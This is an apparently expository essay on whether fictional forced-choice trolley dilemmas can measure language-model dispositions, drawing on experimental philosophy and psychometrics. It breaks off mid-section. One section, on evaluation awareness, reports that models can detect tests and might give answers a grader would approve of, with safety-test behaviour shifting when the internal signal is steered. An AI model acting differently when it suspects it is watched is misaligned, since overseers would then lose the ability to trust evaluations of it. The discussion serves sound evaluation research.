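# Fictional forced-choice dilemmas as a measure of language-model dispositions: the objections from experimental philosophy

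## From thought experiment to test of a language model

A forced-choice dilemma is a short invented story followed by a question that permits only the listed answers, usually two. The respondent cannot reply "neither", "both are equally bad" or "it depends". Researchers now put such dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and infer from the answers what a model values or how it would act. Philosophers invented the best-known dilemmas from the 1960s onwards to argue about moral principles. Around 2000, psychologists and experimental philosophers began giving them to ordinary people, and over the following decades they learned much about how such dilemmas can mislead researchers.

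### How a vignette study works

Experimental philosophy uses empirical methods to test claims that come up in philosophical argument, including philosophers' frequent claims about what ordinary people think. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, give free will as an example. Some philosophers had claimed that most people are natural incompatibilists, who think nobody acts freely if earlier events determine everything a person does. When Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested this in 2006, laypeople tended to say that a person who steals a necklace in a fully determined universe still acts of their own free will.

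The most common tool for such work is the vignette, a short written scenario about which respondents make a judgement or choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, a 2003 vignette study by Joshua Knobe is one of the works that began the current movement. Participants read about the head of a company who learns that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. He cares only about the profits, and he goes ahead. The manipulated feature is whether the programme harms or helps the environment. The response format is a question about whether he brought about that effect intentionally. The experimenter then compares the answers to the two versions. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally, but most deny that he helped it intentionally. If participants are assigned to versions at random and the texts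 are otherwise identical, the gap between the groups comes from the change of harm to help, apart from sampling error.

A comparison of this kind can still be sound if the story is far-fetched or the question nudges people towards "yes", so long as the fault affects both versions equally. Such faults are a bigger problem for a claim about a level ("most people would do this", "this respondent prefers that"), because anything that pushes the answers up or down changes the result. Even a comparison holds only for the materials used. Shaun Nichols and Knobe found in 2007 that people tend to hold an agent in a determined universe responsible when the vignette describes a concrete act, and tend not to when it describes the universe in the abstract. Experimental philosophers spend much of their time checking how results change with the materials, which Sytsma and colleagues describe as "turning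 the dials".

Morals can also be studied empirically without vignettes. In 2009, Eric Schwitzgebel counted missing books in 32 academic libraries to test whether studying ethics makes people behave better. Ethics books were missing more often than comparable books from other parts of philosophy. Library theft is a rough proxy for virtue, but it is actual behavior rather than an answer to a hypothetical question.

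### The trolley cases

The most famous vignettes in the field began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot was examining a doctrine that Catholic writers used in the abortion debate, under which a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She compared two stories. In one, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Although each story exchanges one life for five, Foot took it that the driver should steer towards the one man and that most of us would be appalled at the framing.

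Double effect offers one explanation. The judge needs his victim to die, while the driver would lose nothing if the man on the track survived. Foot preferred a different explanation, that we owe people a strict duty not to injure them and a weaker duty to help them. On her view, the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help five.

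Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the puzzle in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and again in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the later paper, she changed one feature of a case and checked whether a principle still gave the right verdict. In her **switch case**, a trolley is heading for five workmen on the track. Its brakes have failed and the driver has fainted. You are standing by a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman. If you do nothing, you kill nobody but let five people die. Thomson read Foot's solution as the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which implies that you must not throw the switch. She thought you plainly may throw it, so she rejected the principle.

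The **footbridge case** challenges the view that saving the greater number is enough. You are standing on a footbridge over the track, and an out-of-control trolley is heading for five workmen beyond the bridge. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. Next to you, a very large man is leaning over the railing. If you push him onto the track, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. Everybody Thomson asked said that you may not push him. Her explanation was that turning the trolley and pushing the man both redirect an existing threat from five people onto one, but turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, while toppling a man off a bridge does.

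In arguments of this sort, the verdict on a case is evidence for or against a principle, and this shaped how Foot and Thomson built their stories. Guy Kahane points out in his part of Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that they offered thought experiments rather than dilemmas, since the moral question was supposed to be easy and the hard part was finding a principle to fit the answers. A case that nearly everyone answers alike serves this purpose well, but it is a poor tool for telling one respondent from another.

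Psychologists soon began using such dilemmas to study the people who answered them. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) asked why most people accept the sacrifice in the switch case but reject it on the footbridge, when nobody can readily state a principle that separates the two. They suspected that the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of flipping a switch. To test this, they assembled 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal" moral cases like the footbridge, some were "impersonal" ones like the switch or keeping the money in a lost wallet, and some had no moral content, such as choosing between a bus and a train. In each of two experiments, nine people in a brain scanner judged every proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Personal dilemmas produced more activity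 in areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion. In the second experiment, participants who called a personal violation appropriate took longer to answer than those who called it inappropriate, as expected if they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

Nine participants is a very small sample, and Greene and colleagues described their division into personal and impersonal cases as a first cut. The study matters to the history of the instrument because it used trolley cases for a new purpose. Greene and colleagues treated an answer as a fact about the person giving it, to be explained by processes in that person's head, and they said outright that their conclusion was descriptive and settled nothing about right and wrong. They also had scans and reaction times, which gave them some independent evidence of how a judgment came about.

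Engineers and philosophers working on machine ethics, the study of how artificial systems ought to behave, found a further use for the trolley dilemma. They had an obvious version of it in the self-driving car that must hit one pedestrian or several, and they began using the dilemma to test systems, which some philosophers consider a misuse of thought experiments. Language models made such tests very easy to run, since they respond to a written vignette as readily as to any other text. In a 2024 study by Takemoto, an opening example in Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), GPT models' answers to moral dilemmas appeared to favour saving more lives and putting humans before animals. This claim is about a single respondent. It is also about the level of a preference, which a comparison between matched groups does not help to establish, and usually the printed answer is the only evidence.

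### What the test would have to get right

Such tests are usually meant to measure a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A woman has a disposition to return lost property if she generally hands in the wallets she finds, including those she could have kept unseen. Neither returning one wallet nor saying that she would return one establishes that she has this disposition.

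Three further terms describe how a test can succeed or fail at finding a disposition.

- **Reliability** is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should not matter. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and, a minute later, 76 for the same person is unreliable.
- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English may largely measure the English of the pupils who sit it.
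- **External validity** is the degree to which a result holds outside the situations and materials of the study. A drug trial in healthy young men has weak external validity if doctors will mostly prescribe the drug to elderly women.

Reliability comes first because it limits how strongly a test's scores can correlate with anything else. If a test has a reliability coefficient of *r*, where 1 means no random error, the observed correlation cannot exceed √*r*. Lin gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Even if the trait predicted behaviour perfectly, and the behaviour were measured without error, the scores would correlate with the behaviour at no more than about 0.63. Good questionnaires for people are much more reliable; one widely used personality inventory reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. But high reliability does not show that a test measures what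 it is meant to measure. A thermometer made for human bodies gives the same maximum reading every time it is dipped in boiling water, so it is perfectly consistent but cannot measure the water's temperature.

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, argues that studies of language models need two sets of standards that psychologists have tended to keep apart. The psychometric tradition grew out of educational and psychological testing, and its question is what a score means. Evidence comes from the content of the items, from the process that produces the answers, from the way answers to related items hang together, from correlations with other measures and from the consequences of using the scores. The causal inference tradition grew out of experiments, and its question is what a study entitles one to conclude: whether the manipulation caused the change, whether the result generalises,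 whether manipulation and outcome represent what they are supposed to represent, and whether the statistics support the inference. ("Construct validity" appears in both traditions. In the first it is the whole argument for reading a score in a certain way, and in the second it is one requirement among four.)

Both are needed because the same answers often serve as a measure of the model and as the outcome of an experiment. Suppose a researcher asks whether a model becomes less willing to sacrifice one person when that person is a child. If the answers mostly reflect noise rather than willingness, an apparent effect of the child may be noise as well. If the answers do measure willingness, but the child version is also longer or ran at another temperature (the setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each next word), the researcher cannot tell which difference changed the answers.

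Oh and Demberg reported in 2025 that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Lin contrasts their work with Takemoto's. Much of the evidence in Lin's review comes from models that are several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the size of these effects needs to be measured again in current systems. Better engineering could greatly reduce them, but Lin's other point would still apply. Following the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, he argues that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and differences in it cause differences in the score. Decades of research support the assumption that people have such attributes, but researchers have to argue that a model does.

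### From one answer to a disposition

The inference at issue runs through six steps. A researcher invents a scenario, fixes the permitted answers, settles their order and wording, scores the replies, repeats the question, and makes a claim about a disposition. A made-up example, with made-up results, shows how much each step contributes. A model receives this text:

> You control the gates of a city's storm tunnels. A surge of water is heading for five maintenance workers. If you close Gate 4, the surge will turn into a side tunnel and drown one worker there. There is no time to warn anyone. Reply with one letter only. (A) Close Gate 4. (B) Leave Gate 4 open.

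The scenario stipulates that all the deaths are certain and that nothing else can be done. The researcher has to assume that the model's answer respects those stipulations, but critics of unrealistic dilemmas dispute this assumption even for people. The model is also limited to answering A or B. Without that limit, it might have asked how reliable the sensors are or handed the decision to a human operator. Under the limit, it has to choose a letter instead, or its reply counts as a failure to answer.

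To test the effect of option order, the researcher runs the question 100 times as printed and 100 times with the two options swapped, so that "Leave Gate 4 open" comes first. In the first batch the model closes the gate 84 times, leaves it open 10 times, and discusses the problem without choosing 6 times. In the second batch the figures are 58, 36 and 6. The count for closing the gate drops by 26, although only the order of the options has changed. Pooling the batches is a reasonable way to even this out, but the pooled figure averages two layouts, and the model sees only one of them in any run.

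The scoring rule also affects the result. Over both batches, 142 replies close the gate, 46 leave it open and 12 choose neither. A researcher who discards the 12 will report that the model closes the gate in 75.5 per cent of cases, while one who keeps them in the total will report 71 per cent. Both procedures are defensible, but a reader who sees only "the model closes the gate about three times in four" cannot tell which one the researcher used.

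Repeating the test reduces only random error. If the 188 usable replies are treated as independent draws, the 95 per cent interval around 75.5 runs from about 69 to 82, and a hundred times as many runs would make it ten times narrower. But the interval covers only the chance variation in this model's replies to this text in these two layouts, so more runs would not show how the model responds to a second scenario. Lin warns against treating 1,000 outputs of one model as 1,000 participants, because they all come from the same network with the same training. Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers to each layout almost perfectly repeatable, but it would test the model in a condition that may be unlike its ordinary use.

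The researcher then concludes that the model is disposed to sacrifice one person to save several. This claim would apply to lifeboats, hospital wards and battlefields, to reworded versions of the tunnel scenario, and to a real situation in which the model controls Gate 4. The evidence for it is 142 replies to one paragraph about a fictional flood.

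## What the invented scenario changes

Nobody has ever stood at Gate 4, and hardly anyone has had to choose between two tracks with workers on them. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) explain in detail why this might matter for studies of people that use sacrificial dilemmas, vignettes in which harming one person is the only way to save several others. They counted at least 65 original studies since 2000 that had used trolley problems. They worried that psychologists were learning how people respond to trolley problems, but much less about how people make moral judgments.

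### Three kinds of realism

Social psychologists distinguish three ways in which a study can be realistic. A study has experimental realism if it engages the participants and makes them take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble events in their own lives, and psychological realism if it involves the same mental processes as the situations it is meant to explain. One kind does not guarantee another. For example, a computer game can absorb its players without resembling anything in their lives, while a questionnaire about paying bills can be true to life but engage nobody.

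Bauman and colleagues doubt that trolley problems do well on any of the three. Their evidence on experimental realism comes from 84 psychology students, who each read either the switch case or the footbridge case and then said whether the act was wrong and whether the story was funny, was amusing or had made them laugh. In the footbridge group 63 per cent reported laughing at least a little, compared with 33 per cent in the switch group. The appendix pools the three humour questions and gives the same percentages for students who found the story at least a little humorous. The footbridge group also thought the act far more wrong. People tend to laugh at a violation when it strikes them as harmless or impossible, so the researchers suspect that the students had partly disengaged from the moral question. Laughter is weak evidence by itself, since people also laugh when they are uneasy, and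 only about forty students read each story.

The evidence on mundane realism is more direct. When 223 online workers rated the realism of five scenarios from 1 to 7, the footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9. Short scenarios about gay marriage and abortion averaged 6.4 and 6.5. The Heinz dilemma, in which a husband can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, averaged 4.8. It was the standard case in moral psychology before trolley cases replaced it.

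Low ratings matter because many respondents do not accept the story's stipulations. Students ask why the workers cannot step off the track, and they doubt that one man's body would stop a trolley. Someone who thinks the man would probably die without saving anyone is answering a different question from the one asked. In a 2009 study discussed by Bauman and colleagues, Greene and colleagues tried to address this by excluding participants who said they could not take the description seriously, about 5 per cent in one experiment and 12 per cent in another. Disbelief in the stated outcome still affected the remaining participants' choices.

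One way to test a dilemma's psychological realism is to look at how people treat those who disagree with them about it. On ordinary moral issues, people with strong convictions are uncomfortable having a friend, a doctor or an in-law who takes the opposite view. In a demonstration with 48 online workers, only participants who found the trolley stories comparatively realistic showed this pattern for their trolley judgments. The sample is small, and for the switch case the result barely passed the usual threshold of statistical significance (*p* = 0.049).

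Despite these criticisms, Bauman and colleagues think the trade-off between harm to one and harm to several is a proper subject for research, and they accept trolley cases as data if researchers recognise their limits and use other materials too. They object to the fanciful scenarios used to present the trade-off. The same kind of trade-off arises when a hospital administrator allocates a scarce drug or an engineer weighs a product's risks against its benefits.

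### When an artificial case is good enough

Defenders of artificial cases reply that a story with two tracks, six people and no history allows an experimenter to change one thing and hold everything else constant, whereas two real hospital cases would differ in many ways. The psychologist Douglas Mook made the general argument in 1983. As Bauman and colleagues report it, researchers often run an experiment to learn whether something can happen, rather than how often it does. A theory predicts a result under special conditions, and the experimenter creates those conditions to test it. The laboratory setting does not need to resemble a real situation, because it is the theory that is then applied outside the laboratory.

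The reply works under two conditions. First, the process under study must really operate in the artificial setting, as Mook himself required. Bauman and colleagues point out that geneticists can learn about people from fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in both, but that nobody should study human bones in an animal with an exoskeleton. Second, as in any comparison of vignettes, the artificiality must affect both versions equally. The most famous comparison in the field, between the switch and footbridge cases, may not meet this condition. People find the footbridge case funnier and less realistic, so some of the difference in their answers may come from disbelief about the heavy man and the trolley. An experimenter can reduce the problem by keeping the bridge and the man in both versions and changing only how he comes to fall.

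Mook's defence does not cover claims about how often a model makes a given choice, such as "the model closes the gate in 75 per cent of cases". That figure depends partly on which details the experimenter specified or left out, and with different details it might have been 40 per cent.

### Dilemmas as a test of being right

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, objects to a different use of the same stories. Some engineers use moral dilemmas as a benchmark, a set of test items with a scoring rule, and give a system credit for choosing the right option. His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game about self-driving cars about to crash. Visitors chose which of two outcomes they preferred, for instance whether the car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians, the young or the old. The game had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its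 designers published the results. Edmond Awad, one of the designers, said its purpose was purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors soon proposed using the data to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions as if they were votes.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that using dilemmas to score a system's ethics is a category mistake. Philosophers vary a dilemma, as Thomson did, to find out what explains a change in intuitions. They may conclude only that if someone has certain intuitions about the two cases, a particular principle explains them. This doesn't establish which option is right, so a researcher who wants to score answers has to get a standard from elsewhere, usually a survey. The score then shows how closely a system agrees with the people who took the survey. LaCroix objects to presenting that agreement as a measure of ethics,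 but he grants that it can be a sensible thing to measure. Someone who believes that there are no objective moral facts may say that social acceptability is the most anyone could measure, and LaCroix agrees that survey data are the correct tool for measuring it.

LaCroix's premise that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design is doubtful, because Foot and Thomson thought the verdicts on their cases were obvious and used them as evidence against principles. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that premise. Even if everybody agrees that you may not push the man, a system that answers "do not push" has shown that it agrees with them, but not that they are right.

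LaCroix later extended the argument with Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2025), they argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible because any benchmark needs a ground truth to score against, and a ground truth in ethics presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Since philosophers dispute moral realism, they argue, engineers are not entitled to assume it. They add that even if realism were true, a system in use would run into rare situations that no set of test items covers, and in ethics these can be the most dangerous. They would prefer researchers to speak of a system's values, because people who use that word have to say which values they mean and whose.

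LaCroix's central argument does not apply to a researcher who only wants to know a model's dispositions, because measuring a disposition requires no correct answer. A pollster can find out which party people support without knowing which party deserves support. The lack of a correct answer can even be useful, since competent respondents all agree on a simple sum but may differ on a hard dilemma according to what they give weight to. The argument does apply once a researcher ranks models from less to more ethical, or counts every departure from the human majority as an error, because both practices treat some answers as correct.

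Another of his arguments, from *A Category Mistake*, a post on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), applies fully here. He shows how researchers who set out to learn which decision is ethically correct end up answering a different question. Their data can at best show which decision the majority prefers, and strictly show only which one most respondents say they prefer. A study of dispositions makes similar substitutions when it sets out to learn what a model would do if it controlled the gate but records the letter that the model prints after a story about a gate. Psychologists have tested whether people's answers match their actions by staging real-life versions of the trolley case.

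### What artificiality means for a language model

A trolley story is artificial for a person partly because reading about a bridge is very unlike standing on one. That contrast mostly disappears for a language model. If a model ran a city's storm tunnels, the water levels and staff messages would reach it as text, just as the vignette does. One could conclude that the objection from realism applies only to people and can be dropped.

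Unlike a control room's logs, which contain a great deal that has no bearing on any moral problem, a vignette is written to pose one. So the objection remains, but as a question about how the vignette differs from the text a model would receive if the situation were real, and whether those differences change the model's answer.

### The story points out what matters

The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts are relevant, so a model reading it doesn't have to. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call such vignettes "pre-highlighted" and describe how they are edited. The writer keeps details with obvious moral importance, describes them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and cuts striking but irrelevant details, such as the weather or a brand name. The writer also presents the story as an explicit dilemma, typically ending in a forced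 choice. Since readers normally assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, they can treat every remaining detail as relevant.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this helps. In the first, six models (including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3) and lay people recruited online responded to 12 vignettes from four published collections. Respondents had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgment and name any further information they would want, rather than simply choose. The researchers kept only the best human answer to each vignette, which set a higher standard than the average person's answer. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models beat the lay answers at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the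 five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, developed from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. No model beat the lay answers at identifying relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse. Claude and DeepSeek had outperformed people in the first experiment. Models and people performed about equally well at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

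The reversal is real but moderate in size. The statistical model gives each system a score β relative to the lay answers, and a system with score β wins a comparison against the lay answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its expected share of wins fell from about 53 per cent to about 41 per cent.

The cause is harder to identify. The second set of scenarios was new as well as cluttered, so the models may have lost the benefit of the highlighting, of having seen the texts before, or both. The raters are another source of doubt. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment, and their answers scored no better than those of lay people. Philosophers may have no advantage with everyday cases, or online raters may be unable to see it, in which case the scores partly reflect what such raters find persuasive.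 All six models also date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors may be better at picking out the relevant facts.

Even so, the experiment shows that a forced-choice dilemma doesn't test whether a model would notice the danger on its own. The storm-tunnel vignette states outright that closing Gate 4 will drown a worker, so it measures how a model answers once it has been told of the harm. A real control system would have water-level readings, a list of gates and perhaps a staff roster showing that somebody had gone into the side tunnel. A model could leave the gate open in every run of the vignette and still close it in practice, because it never connected the roster with the gate. People who ask whether a model is disposed to avoid killing usually want to know whether it would also spot the danger.

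### The story is already familiar

Trolley cases are now familiar even to many human respondents, so researchers can no longer rely on their strangeness to prevent rehearsed answers. Bauman and colleagues found that 64 per cent of a group of 70 psychology students recognised the switch case, although neither researchers nor lecturers had introduced them to such cases. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where many psychologists find participants, the figure was 30 per cent overall but 85 per cent among the most active one per cent.

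A language model may have had much more exposure to these cases, since its training text can include the original vignettes, the survey results and decades of commentary. If a prompt resembles something in that material, the model may reproduce the usual response to the familiar text and take too little account of what the prompt itself says.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Dillion and colleagues (2023) had reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that it looked almost the same but meant something very different. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the reworded versions, from −4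 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models each rated both sets ten times.

| Change of wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" / "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" / "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" / "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

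Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved the average human rating by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

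The study used one-sentence items with a rating scale, so it does not directly show what happens with forced choices, and all four models are now old. The explanation is also an inference, because Schröder and colleagues did not check whether the items were in the training data. They also did not make equally small changes to unpublished sentences, which would have shown whether the models overlook a changed word in any text or only in familiar text. Some of their rewordings are absurd, such as one in which a person closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". The instructions warned that strange wording was not an error, but a model might still have treated it as one.

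If the effect holds for dilemmas, it undermines the best argument for artificial cases, which is that a researcher can isolate a variable by changing one fact in a standard case. This only works if the respondent registers the change. A model that still answers the standard case will show no effect of the new fact, and the researcher may mistake that failure for a firm principle. This mistake is presumably more likely if the prompt names the trolley problem instead of just describing it.

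### The story leaves out most of the facts

The vignette also contains little information, and people ask for more, such as who the workers are and whether anyone from the railway could help. A model under forced choice has to answer without these facts, and it might have answered differently with them.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses 302 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection. Each offers two actions, one of which breaks a common moral rule such as "do not kill". In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o write up to three variants of each dilemma, with the same two actions, and reviewed the variants by hand. One variant spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced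 strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family".

They put every version to 22 models, in three question formats and both option orders, with ten repetitions of each combination, or 60 answers per version. The measure is a simple difference:

shift = P(breaks the rule | variant) − P(breaks the rule | original)

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rule. In the variants, nearly all of them moved towards breaking it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had kept to the rules very strictly moved about as far as those that had wavered, so a model's firmness in the original dilemmas did not predict how much added detail would shift its answers.

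Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted about as much as the models' did, but in response to different details. Their largest shift, 12.2 points, came when the story involved someone close to them. Vivid suffering shifted their answers by 10.5 points and explicit benefits by 8.3, whereas explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its answers would shift as theirs did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, matched the human answers on only 35 per cent of the original scenarios, yet its shifts under emotional detail correlated with people's at 0.61. With 20 scenarios, such correlations are very uncertain.

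Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the experiment had no variants with morally irrelevant added text. The additions gave reasons only for breaking the rule. Some of the shift might therefore have occurred with any change to the text. A control variant that mentioned the colour of the hostages' coats would help show how much.

If most of the variation is a response to the content, it is not obviously a fault. A sensible person also gives weight to who is in danger and what is at stake, and a disposition is always a tendency to act in certain circumstances. Researchers go wrong when they leave those circumstances out of their conclusions. A model that breaks the rule in 45 per cent of runs of the bare story, and in 55 per cent when the strangers become relatives, will look like a rule-keeper in one study and a rule-breaker in another. Neither figure is the model's true level, and there is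 no special reason to treat the bare story as neutral.

This result seems to conflict with the one about reworded items, where models hardly reacted to changes that people found decisive. The two studies used different models, measures and kinds of change, so they cannot be compared directly. But the results would be consistent if models respond well to a consideration that the text spells out and poorly to one that depends on a single changed word. That would also fit what Kilov and colleagues found when models had to pick out relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Nobody has yet varied all of these factors in one experiment.

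### The story looks like a test

People in a psychology study know that they are in one, and they may change their behaviour as a result. Bauman and colleagues suggest, for example, that participants may be too polite to tell a researcher that the scenario is absurd. A model may be able to tell from the text alone that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The newest measurements suggest that the ability is widespread. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. In each of the three families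 of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. Studies of models' internal activations support this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read only the activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined.

A model that can answer the question "is this a test?" may not raise it unprompted, and Li and colleagues say that they measured only the ability to answer. They also cite experiments on other models in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signal for evaluation and saw behaviour in safety tests change. The direction of any effect is hard to predict. A model might give the answer it expects a grader to approve of, or it might treat the deaths as fictional and simply count them. These measurements do not show whether either happens with trolley cases.

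Forced-choice dilemmas are full of cues that can make a model suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the reasons that models give for this suspicion. One category is task formatting, such as multiple-choice options and stiff, formal questions. Another is the recollection of known benchmarks. A classic trolley vignette with options A and B fits both categories.

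Researchers can rewrite the question in a natural style and invent a new story, but the stakes are harder to disguise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raises this difficulty in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a model that knows roughly how people use it could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details. It could also reasonably suspect a test if a prompt put it in sole charge of a city's storm tunnels, with five lives at risk and no time to call anyone.

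## What a choice between two answers leaves out

The storm-tunnel prompt allows the model to reply with only one letter, and researchers still use instructions like this. In a prompt from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, a model reads descriptions of two states of the world and must reply with only "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer.

A respondent may answer "A" for several different reasons. It may prefer A. It may think the options equally good and pick one because it must. It may lack a fact that would settle the matter. Or it may reject the question, because it considers both options wrong or thinks someone else should decide. A researcher who sees only the letter will count all of these as preferences for A.

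Sometimes studies openly merge refusals with choices. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. When a model occasionally declined, saying that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose from the available options and coded whatever it chose.

A made-up example shows how much can depend on this. A model compares A with B 100 times and may also answer "it depends". It picks A 30 times, B 10 times and "it depends" 60 times. Now the researcher removes the third option. If the 40 definite answers stay as they were and *k* of the other 60 go to A, then

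A's share = (30 + *k*) / 100, where *k* can be anything from 0 to 60

A could therefore get anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. If the undecided answers split in the same proportion as the definite ones, A gets 75 per cent. If they split evenly, it gets 60. So a forced-choice score of 75 per cent may come from a model with a firm view in every comparison or from one with a view in only 40 of them.

### How undecided people split

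McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, ran an experiment much like this with people. Each of 15 questions described two patients who both needed the one available kidney and who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty participants had to choose a patient each time, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

In the forced group, the more popular patient in each pair received 751 votes in total and the less popular one 149. In the other group, the totals were 581 and 74, with 275 coin flips. The table compares ways of handling undecided answers in the made-up example and in the kidney study.

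| Treatment of undecided answers | Made-up example: share for A | Kidney study: share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|
| None go to the leading option | 30% | 62.5% |
| Half go to each option | 60% | 77.3% |
| Discard them | 75% | 88.7% |
| All go to the leading option | 90% | 92.0% |
| Actual result under forced choice | – | 83.4% |

The actual result lies between those given by the two usual corrections, both of which McElfresh and colleagues rejected statistically (*p* < 0.01). That test probably overstates the certainty, since each person cast 15 votes and these are not independent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient, so many people who would rather not decide evidently lean one way.

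People can be undecided for several reasons, which McElfresh and colleagues turned into mathematical models. Each possible response gets a score *S*, and the probability of a response *r* is

P(*r*) = e^(*S_r*) / (e^(*S*_coin) + e^(*S*_A) + e^(*S*_B))

In one model, the score for patient A is the difference between the overall values of the two patients, *u*(A) − *u*(B), and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold. Coin flips are then most likely when the patients are about equally deserving. In another, A's score is *u*(A), so coin flips become likely when neither patient seems a good candidate. In a third, a model of conflict, A's score is its *smallest* advantage over B on any one feature, so people flip the coin unless one patient is better in every respect. A choice between a young heavy drinker and an old teetotaller could then lead to a coin flip even if the respondent thinks one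 of them is more deserving overall.

These differences affect what would change the respondent's mind. Someone who is indifferent should choose A as soon as A becomes slightly better, but someone torn between age and drinking habits may remain undecided. Economists can use money to detect the difference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants could select several items from a menu. Those who selected everything received a random item and kept their full payment, while those who selected only some lost part of their payment if they later switched to an item they had left out. Indifferent people therefore had nothing to lose by selecting everything. It is hard to see how to offer a language model the same incentive.

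### When the way of asking reverses the judgment

Respondents may have had no settled preference before they were asked, which is a more serious problem than the difficulty of recovering a preference from an answer. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this by testing procedure invariance, the principle that logically equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking of two options. Across six studies with a total of 719 participants, they compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few.

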